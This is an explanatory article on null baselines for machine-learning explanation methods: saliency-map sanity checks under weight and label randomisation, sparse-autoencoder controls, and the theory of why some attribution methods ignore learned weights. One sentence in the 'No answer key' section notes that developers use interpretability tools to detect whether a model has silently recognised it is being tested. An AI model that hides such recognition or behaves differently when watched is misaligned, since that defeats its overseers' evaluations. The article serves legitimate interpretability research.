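# Null baselines for explanation methods: randomly initialised models and the black-box model as its own explainer

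## What is a null baseline, and why does an explanation need one?

A null baseline is a comparison case for judging explanations of machine-learning models. An explanation method produces an explanation of what a trained model has learned, or of why it gives its outputs. A researcher builds a null baseline by removing what the explanation should depend on, usually the model's training, and running the method again. If the second result looks or scores much like the first, the first was poor evidence about what the model had learned.

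### Networks and the methods that explain them

Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps that turn an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The numbers that fix the arithmetic are the network's weights, also called parameters. The weights start out random, and this state is called the network's random initialisation. Training gradually adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Whatever the network learns ends up in the weights, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out. A randomly initialised model therefore has the same architecture, or layout of steps, as its trained counterpart but has learned nothing.

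Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between an input and its output. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

Anyone with a model's file can print every weight, but the printout is "simply millions of raw numbers", as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) put it in the university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Researchers call such a model a black box because nobody can read its workings directly from those numbers, and they have developed several families of methods to explain it.

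A saliency map assigns an importance value to every part of an input, and for images it is usually shown as a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a toy model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. With a deep network and a more elaborate method, it is much harder to see how the explanation depends on the weights.

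Concept-based explanations are expressed in ideas that people use, rather than in pixels or words. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) study models that predict a star rating from a restaurant review. They estimate how the prediction would change if the reviewer had thought differently about the food, service, noise or ambiance. To do this, they use a proxy model, a second network that learns to imitate the black box and whose internal states are easier to manipulate in a meaningful way.

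Probes and sparse autoencoders both work on activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property, say the sentiment of a sentence, from the activations of a larger network. It can find information that the larger network never uses, a limitation that Wu and colleagues mention. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

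x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here the d's are the directions and nearly all of the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. The dictionaries are big. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions to describe activations of 2,304 numbers. Some newer tools skip the dictionary and describe the activations in ordinary prose.

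### No answer key

The true explanation of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so there is nothing to check these methods' output against. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who had the true explanation would not need the method. The problem is worst where the stakes are high. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Would this change your answer?* that AI developers apply these tools to questions such as whether a model has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. There is no independent way to check the answers to such questions.

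When there is no known correct explanation to compare against, people judge explanations by how they look. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that this habit conflates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. If it is attached to a classifier, it will produce fluent reasons for each decision, but nothing ties those reasons to what the classifier computed. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

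Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" because of the grass behind the animal. A saliency map that highlights the dog would look right, while one that highlights the grass would look like a mistake even though it is the better explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues trace this problem to people judging maps from the picture and the label alone, without reference to the model. They raise the same objection to scoring a map numerically by its overlap with a box drawn around the object. Adebayo and colleagues note that an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using a trained model or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some published saliency maps.

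Instead of judging an explanation by how it looks, we can give it a proxy score, a measurable quantity that should be higher for better explanations. For a sparse autoencoder, the score might be how closely its reconstruction matches the original activations. For other methods, it might be how well the explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. Scores are an improvement on looks, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) points out that a predictor given both the explanation and the input values could score fairly well even if the explanation is pure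 noise, because the input values carry information of their own.

Neither habit includes a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes such a test a formal requirement called independence, under which a check counts only if it could refute the explanation.

### The negative control

The standard laboratory tool for this purpose is the negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain that scientists repeat the experiment with the key ingredient neutralised or left out, and any effect that still appears must come from something else. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. Some wells on the test plate receive a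 candidate compound and others receive none. The film should grow freely in the untreated wells. If it does not, a clear well elsewhere on the plate is no evidence that a compound works. Hunter and colleagues also describe a study of brain stimulation and motor learning in which some participants who received no stimulation showed a significant change in response accuracy, which made it harder to credit the changes among stimulated participants to the treatment.

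A network with random weights can serve as a null baseline for an explanation method because it lacks what a trained model has learned. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists comparison with random or naive explanations as a frequent way to evaluate explanations. For example, an evaluator can check that an extracted concept carries more information than randomly sampled concepts.

Under the most common definition, described by Bots and colleagues, a negative control must not only leave out the ingredient but also be open to the same sources of bias as the real comparison. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, illustrates why this matters. A probe may find a physical quantity in a trained network's activations, but a random network of the same shape also computes many smooth functions of position and time, and a probe can use those too. The study therefore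 ran the same analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of this null group. Shuffling the physical quantity across grid points would have taken less computation, but it was far too easy a control to beat, because shuffling destroys smoothness and every concept in the data comfortably beat the shuffled version.

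A null baseline can rule out findings that would pass an ordinary test against chance. In 2009 neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that standard analyses picked out brain regions that predicted the emotional content. The analyses had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, where saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses have produced plausible findings from random weights. A statistical correction removes the salmon result, but not the harder cases in that collection, where an effect is large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with a randomised network.

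This can happen because a random network still transforms its input in an orderly way. Mucsányi and colleagues cite a result in which training only a final layer on top of an image network with random weights gave about 4% accuracy on a thousand-class task, where blind guessing would give 0.1%. A sensible baseline for a claim about learning is therefore closer to 4% than to 0.1%.

### Two nulls and three outcomes

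Replacing trained weights with random ones tests whether an explanation depends on what was learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the model being explained and checked whether the saliency maps changed. When the explainer is itself a network, such as a proxy model, a researcher can randomise the explainer instead and check whether it still scores as well.

The other null uses the unmodified black-box model as the explainer, to test whether the explainer adds anything to the model it started from. A model is perfectly faithful to its own behaviour, but Mucsányi and colleagues remark that treating a system as its own explanation defeats the purpose. The comparison still makes sense for an explainer that begins as a copy of the black box and is then trained further, as Wu and colleagues' proxy models are. The further training aims to gather everything relevant to a concept,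 such as service, in one part of the network's internal state. Swapping in that part from another review should then change the predicted rating as a changed opinion of the service would. To construct the null, Wu and colleagues skip the further training and make the same swap in the original model. That model still predicts ratings as well as before, so the test is whether the swap has the right effect. If it does, the further training was unnecessary.

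The results of these comparisons are easy to misread, partly because authors use the word "fail" for opposite outcomes. When researchers randomise the weights of the model being explained, a map that depended on the learned weights should change substantially. A method fails this test if it gives the same map before and after randomisation.

When explainers are compared by score, a bad score for the null baseline counts in favour of the trained explainer. Wu and colleagues tested an explainer with random weights and the untouched black box, and reported that these baselines "fail catastrophically". This means that a model not trained to explain cannot do well on their benchmark, and that the trained explainer does better because of its further training.

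It is a warning sign when an explanation method only ties with its null baseline. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their sparse autoencoders at or near random values throughout training and compared them with fully trained ones. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Without the 0.87 for comparison, the 0.90 would look excellent. Karvonen and colleagues found a different kind of tie when they had a language model predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a second model's behaviour. Access to any of three tools for reading the second model's activations did not improve the predictions over those made from the transcript alone.

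When an explainer only ties with its null baseline, it may have found nothing, or the score may have failed to detect what it found. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) argues that even a clear win over the baseline does not prove the specific effect attributed to a candidate, because a null control tests only whether a criterion can tell meaningful candidates from empty ones.

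The word "baseline" has another meaning in work on saliency maps, which can cause confusion. Integrated Gradients, a widely used saliency method, requires a baseline input that stands for the absence of any feature, such as an all-black image or a text of only padding. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from this blank input to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs. The blank input is part of the method's computation and does not change the model's weights. One experiment can use both kinds of baseline. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, ran Integrated Gradients with its blank input on networks whose weights they had randomised.

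## What happens to saliency maps when a network's weights are randomised?

When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained networks, some popular saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. This weight-randomisation test has since become a routine check on new explanation methods, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) calls it "highly recognised" in the field. The 2018 study also introduced a second test, which trains the network on shuffled labels.

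### The methods and their formulas

In what follows, x is the input image, treated as a list of pixel values, and S(x) is the network's score for the class under explanation. A saliency method turns x into a map E(x) with one number per pixel. The simplest map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that matters, if the score has already levelled off, and gradient maps tend to look noisy. Gradient times input tries to improve on this by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value (⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel):

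E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

In the same notation, with x̄ for the blank input, Integrated Gradients is:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Guided Backpropagation alters the calculation of the gradient itself. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Many networks contain ReLUs, which are steps that keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. At a ReLU, the ordinary rule passes the backward signal R on only where the forward activation f was positive. Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative backward signal:

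Rˡ = 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · 1[fˡ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹

Each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. The superscript l numbers the layers.

GradCAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and its last convolutional layer produces a set of low-resolution grids Aᵏ, called feature maps. GradCAM averages the gradient of the score over the Z positions of each grid to get a weight αₖ, and then adds up the weighted grids, keeping only the positive part:

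αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

E(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The GradCAM map, enlarged to the size of the image, is a soft blob over the region that contributed to the class score. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

SmoothGrad can be added to any of these methods. It averages the maps for N copies of the image, each with different random noise gᵢ:

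E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ)

### Randomising the network and comparing the maps

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Its top five predictions included the correct label 93.9% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, which has no convolutions, on two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

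"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer, which computes the class scores, and works down towards the input. Layers already randomised stay random, so the network loses more of its training at each step until all of it is random. For Inception v3 this takes 17 steps, one per block of layers, and the paper recomputes the maps at each step and compares them with the originals. Independent randomisation randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained values everywhere else, which shows how much a map depends on that layer. The new weights come from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gives the same results.

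They compared maps by eye and with four numerical measures. Two of these are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the two rankings agree. The signed version uses the values as they are, while the absolute version drops their signs first. If randomisation turns a pixel's value from +0.9 to −0.9, the pixel falls from near the top of the signed ranking to near the bottom, but its place in the absolute ranking stays the same.

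The other two measures come from image processing, and the study used them only for the ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures within a moving window, here five pixels wide, and combines these comparisons into one score. The histogram of gradients (HOG) measure makes a histogram of the edge directions in each 16-by-16-pixel cell, then correlates the histograms of the two maps.

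Adebayo and colleagues compared real saliency maps for 50 images with pure noise to find what score indicates no similarity. All four similarity measures were within 0.005 of zero. This calibration is useful but limited, because it gives the chance level only for a map compared with pixel-by-pixel noise. Two smooth, blob-like maps, such as those GradCAM produces, could score well above zero even if they were unrelated.

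### Which maps changed

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially under cascading randomisation, so Adebayo and colleagues said that both methods pass. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail because their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. The same methods passed and failed when single layers were randomised.

The study's most striking example used a related network, Inception v4, trained to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. The researchers computed a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray, then randomised every weight in the network and computed the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a viewer could not tell that the second came from a network with random weights.

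The evidence on Guided GradCAM is weaker than that on Guided Backpropagation. A peer reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submission pointed out that its Guided GradCAM images looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation images beside them. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, so it must be zero wherever GradCAM is zero, but the reviewer found a corner where it was not. If a programming error caused this, the submission had in effect tested Guided Backpropagation twice. The published version still reports the two methods together as failures.

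Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. In the study's main example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remains visible after several blocks of Inception v3 have been randomised, and the maps still resemble the originals by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. The signed rank correlation, however, falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random, because randomisation scrambles the signs. Both methods multiply by pixel values, which randomisation does not change, so the object's shape can remain visible even when the map no longer shows which parts count for or against the class.

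Whether gradient times input and Integrated Gradients pass depends on the choice of measure. On Inception v3, their signed correlations follow the same curve as those of the gradient, so this measure cannot distinguish the two doubtful methods from one that passes. Judged by eye, Integrated Gradients fails, and the reviewer just mentioned listed it alongside Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues gave no verdict, but described a discrepancy between visual perception and numerical ranking.

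GradCAM has a similar problem, because its SSIM curve is at the top of the chart, close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the methods that failed. Judged by SSIM alone, GradCAM would have failed too. Its high score may be due to the smoothness of its maps, but we can't tell from this study, which did not measure how similar two unrelated GradCAM maps would be. The conclusion that GradCAM passes is based on rank correlations and visual inspection, and people who cite it often leave that out.

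### Shuffled labels

The label-randomisation test is a less drastic comparison because it uses a network that has learned something, though not how images relate to their correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It could only do this by memorising individual images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then computed saliency maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels.

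The argument for the test uses a medical example. Suppose a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations are the same as those for a network trained on the real diagnoses, they cannot have explained anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The results, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, largely repeat those of the first test. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more broken up. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, so they would look plausible to anyone who did not know about the labels. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs flipped but the digit stayed clearly recognisable. The effect is strongest on images like these, where the background is zero, because any method that multiplies by the pixel value must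 leave the background blank.

This test has a weaker rationale than the first. Another reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper observed that the features that help a network memorise an image might be the same ones that help it classify the image, so a faithful map could look similar in both cases. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see a difference, which seems about right. An unchanged map is a reason for suspicion in this test, whereas with fully random weights it is much closer to proof that the map does not depend on what the network learned.

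### The edge detector, and what an insensitive method cannot do

To interpret the failures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on the network. Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had reacted least to randomisation, also produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's output. When the researchers blanked out everything except the edges of an image, the maps from these methods looked much as they had for the full image.

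Edges usually outline the main object in a photograph, which is usually what the label refers to. A picture of edges therefore often matches what a person expects the network to use, and the study warns of confirmation bias when people read it as an explanation.

The reviewers were less convinced by the resemblance between the maps and edge-detector output. One noted that networks do process edges and shapes, so some resemblance is to be expected even from a good explanation. Another found the two only somewhat similar and thought that the remaining differences could reflect the model. These are fair objections to using the resemblance as evidence, but they do not affect the randomisation results, which show directly that the maps stay the same when the weights change.

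A method that is insensitive to a model's weights cannot help debug the model, because the fault lies in what the model has learned, and the map would look the same without it. Nor can the method help find outliers in the training data or explain the relationship between inputs and outputs that the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map might still be informative about the network's architecture, which shapes what the network computes even before training. They describe the paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

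Passing the tests tells us much less about a method than failing them does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that assign importance to input features, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random noise would do very well.

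### The same check on music classifiers

The weight-randomisation test requires only an explanation method and a network, so it is easy to apply in other fields. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) used it on audioLIME, a version of LIME for explaining music classifiers. LIME switches parts of an input on and off, records how the black-box model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights, one for each part, are the explanation. The parts are patches of pixels for images and instruments for audioLIME. A separation program splits a clip into, say, piano, guitar, bass and drums, and audioLIME remixes the clip with every combination of them present or absent.

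Haunschmid and colleagues first gave classifiers a known flaw by training them to tell guitar from piano on clips in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. One version scored 99.9% on test clips with the same pairing but 12.6% on clips where drums accompanied the piano, so it had evidently learned to detect drums. When a classifier misclassified such a piano clip as guitar, audioLIME gave the drums the highest weight more than 99% of the time, whichever program separated the instruments.

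They then ran audioLIME on ten randomly initialised classifiers, using a two-second snippet of each test song. LIME will fit weights to any classifier, trained or not, and the weights for a single clip may or may not look reasonable, so they could learn little from one explanation. Instead, they counted how often each instrument ranked first across the whole test set. Drums nearly always ranked first for the trained classifiers, but the top instrument appeared random for the untrained ones.

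They conclude that audioLIME does not create deceptive explanations. Their tallies support this, but they acknowledge that an untrained classifier can still produce a reasonable-looking explanation of an individual clip, and many users of such a tool will only ever look at one clip at a time.

### Vision transformers and other recent networks

The networks in the 2018 study are old by the field's standards, and none is a vision transformer. This now common design cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. Several groups have since run the weight-randomisation test on transformers, mostly to check their own methods.

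Some of those methods pass clearly. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of a small transformer, DeiT-small, from the top down, which destroyed the maps. The evidence is a set of example pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports numbers for a transformer designed to be interpretable, and its maps bear little similarity to the originals after randomisation. The size of the drop depends somewhat on the measure, since rank correlation falls more steeply than Pearson correlation near the final classification layer.

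Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five established methods on eight networks, including two transformers. They randomised ten randomly chosen layers, computed maps for pictures of cats and dogs, and defined degradation as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. A value of 1 means the two maps are uncorrelated. The table gives their results on five of the networks for the three methods the 2018 study also covered. The ResNets are convolutional, and the two transformers are ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16.

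| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50, trained from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (magnitude) | 0.788 | 0.848 | 0.998 | 0.832 | 0.785 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.994 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| GradCAM | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.904 | 0.693 | 0.571 |

All three depend considerably on the weights, on transformers as well as on convolutional networks. But GradCAM, one of the two methods singled out as passing in 2018, changed the least of the five methods on all eight networks. On ViT-L/16, its maps kept an average correlation of about 0.43 with the originals. Smoothness may again explain part of this. Only ten layers were random, so the figures are not comparable with those for a fully random network. The two ResNet-50 columns use the same architecture and methods, but the maps of the pretrained network changed far more.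 The score therefore reflects how the network was trained as well as how the method works, and a pass mark chosen on one network may not suit another.

With other methods, much more of the original map survives, even when the whole network is random. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated cascading randomisation on two convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16, with particular attention to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP methods pass the output score back layer by layer, with each neuron dividing its share among its inputs according to their contributions. On ViT-B/16, one LRP rule kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 and a HOG similarity of 0.469 after full randomisation, the highest rank correlation of any method tested. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, a different LRP rule kept 0.341 and 0.457. In ReLU networks without additive constants, this second rule gives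 the same map as gradient times input, so the 2018 finding about gradient times input has held up.

The finding that test results depend on the similarity measure has also held up. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, a clear failure by that measure. But the rank correlation across patches had turned negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. By these other two measures, nothing of the original map remained. The cosine is misleading because the map is smooth and all its values are positive. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 would have a cosine of about 0.99.

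*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) finds disagreement among the original measures. After the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were randomised, maps from SplitLRP, an LRP variant, scored about 1.00 on rank correlation and 0.99 on HOG, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM. Only SSIM showed a clear change here, although in 2018 it had made GradCAM, a sensitive method, look insensitive. No measure is reliably the strictest, and a test result means little without the name of the measure and some idea of what unrelated maps of the same type would score.

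*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the backward calculations that produce the maps. It treats each calculation as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measures how far this distribution moves when the weights are randomised. The distance runs from 0 for identical calculations to 1 for calculations with no path in common. Randomisation brought it close to 1, even where the maps stayed similar. The calculation had therefore changed almost completely, and the similarity arose when it was reduced to one number per pixel. As the paper acknowledges, this does not solve the problem with the maps, because the person using the explanation sees only the map.

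## Why do some methods give an untrained network the same map?

A saliency map depends on the image, the network's architecture and its weights. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned but leaves the image and architecture unchanged. If a method's maps depend mainly on the image and architecture, an untrained network will get nearly the same map as a trained one. This happens in several ways, which affect different methods.

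### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply gradients by pixel values. Suppose an image is a strip of eight pixels, three white (1) and five black (0), and a model's score is w · x, so its gradient is w. The table shows gradient times input for two models with unrelated weights.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
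| Image x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights, model A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Weights, model B | −3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Map, model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map, model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps are blank wherever the image is black, so both show the outline of the white object. At two of the three remaining pixels, the maps have opposite signs. The absolute rank correlation between the maps is 0.94 and the signed one is −0.34. The plain gradient maps, which are the two rows of weights, have an absolute rank correlation of −0.01. A heat map that shows only magnitudes would therefore make two unrelated models look almost the same.

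Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet photographs, multiplying each one separately by two random vectors and comparing the products. The photograph dominated the result even when the vectors differed drastically. Gradients of deep networks tend to look noisy, so they think methods that multiply the gradient by the input could conceivably return mostly the input.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) gives the same explanation for the failures of Integrated Gradients on images, and extends it to DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which also have an input multiplier. It notes that Guided Backpropagation has no such multiplier and must fail for another reason.

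### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) works out that reason for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. All the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero.

Consider one small patch y of the image. Filter wᵢ gives the response wᵢ · y, which the ReLU keeps only if it is positive, and the output layer multiplies what is left by a weight vᵢ. The ordinary gradient for the patch is:

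Σᵢ vᵢ · 1[wᵢ · y > 0] · wᵢ

The filters that pass through the ReLU all point at least slightly in the direction of y, because wᵢ · y is positive. Their components perpendicular to y are random and cancel, so the average of these filters is a multiple of y. The gradient, however, weights each filter by vᵢ, which is negative as often as it is positive, so the copies of y cancel too and only noise remains.

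Guided Backpropagation also discards negative backward signals, which replaces vᵢ with max(vᵢ, 0). Now nothing cancels the copies of y. If c is the standard deviation of the weights and |y| the length of the patch vector, the average term is:

E[max(v, 0)] · E[1[w · y > 0] · w] = (c²/2π) · y/|y|

The calculation returns the direction of the patch, whichever class score it starts from. Together, the patches form an approximate copy of the image.

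The copy is good only if the network has many filters relative to the size of each filter. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input, so the number of units needed is enormous. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

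An older method, DeconvNet, discards negative backward signals but ignores which units were active on the forward pass. In the simple network it produces noise, because filters pointing away from the patch count as much as those pointing towards it. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, changes this. The largest response is usually positive, and the backward signal returns only to the unit that produced it, so the signal mostly reaches active units even though DeconvNet doesn't check for them. Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat. DeconvNet gave noise on the random network and a recognisable cat after they added max-pooling. On a random VGG-16, which is much deeper and has max-pooling, both DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient was noise.

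Training changes these maps, but the change has little to do with the network's decision. Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. When they kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers above them, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The map became blurry when they randomised only the first convolutional layer.

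The blurring is hard to reconcile with the 2018 finding that Guided Backpropagation maps never changed, however much of the network was random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that partly explains the conflict. The bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues' own maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. So the method is insensitive to later layers, but the claim that it ignores the weights altogether was too strong.

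*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the argument to other methods that filter the backward signal, including some forms of LRP. It shows that the weights do not have to be Gaussian as long as they are isotropic, meaning that a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. In tests on VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring, which is isotropic but not Gaussian, gave maps about as close to the image as Gaussian weights did. Weights drawn from a uniform distribution on a cube, which is neither, gave maps that were clearly less close to the image. Maps from the random network were also closer to the image than maps from the trained one, as the theory predicts, because training makes the filters less evenly spread across directions.

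### Products of non-negative matrices

In LRP and its relatives, a rule fixes how each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs. Under one common rule, the z⁺-rule, only positive contributions count. If hᵢ is the activation of lower neuron i and wᵢⱼ its weight to upper neuron j, then neuron i receives this fraction of neuron j's relevance:

Z⁺ᵢⱼ = max(0, wᵢⱼhᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wₖⱼhₖ)

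Each layer thus contributes a matrix with no negative entries, and the map is the product of these matrices applied to whatever relevance the top of the network supplies. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of layers grows. A rank-one matrix has columns that are all multiples of a single vector c, so it can be written C = cγᵀ. Applied to any vector v, it gives

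Cv = c(γᵀv)

where γᵀv is a single number. The later layers can change v, but this only rescales the map or flips its sign. Since researchers rescale maps before displaying them, the effect of the later layers disappears.

A network with two neurons in each layer can show this. Suppose the first upper neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 40% to the second, while the second upper neuron passes 30% and 70% to them. The columns of the matrix are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). To keep the arithmetic short, let every layer have the same matrix. The first top neuron stands for "cat" and the second for "dog".

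| Layers crossed | Relevance starting from "cat" | Relevance starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.520) | (0.390, 0.610) |
| 4 | (0.433, 0.567) | (0.425, 0.575) |

The two explanations disagree after one layer about which neuron matters more, but they are nearly identical after four. Each new column is a non-negative combination of the previous columns, so its direction lies between theirs, and the angle between the columns keeps narrowing. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, every power of the matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has columns at right angles to each other.

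The theorem excludes cases where the matrices approach a matrix with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. It also concerns infinite products, while real networks are finite. But when Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became indistinguishable, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, after seven multiplications.

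They then measured the effect in real networks by passing two random relevance vectors down from the top and comparing the results at the bottom. Even in a six-layer network, the z⁺-rule gave a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. On VGG-16, its maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class were almost identical. The maps still vary from image to image, because every matrix depends on the activations, but they give very little information about why the network chose one class over another.

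The proof covers Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the α1β0 version of LRP, all of which use the z⁺-rule or a similar non-negative rule. For PatternAttribution and the common α2β1 version of LRP, which allows some negative entries, the evidence for convergence is experimental. Guided Backpropagation is also insensitive to later layers, but the theorem does not apply to it because its matrices contain negative weights and its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear.

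The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM avoid the problem. So do the basic LRP rule, which matches gradient times input, and LIME and SHAP, which treat the model as a black box. Avoiding the problem doesn't guarantee that a method passes the weight-randomisation test, since several of these methods multiply by the input.

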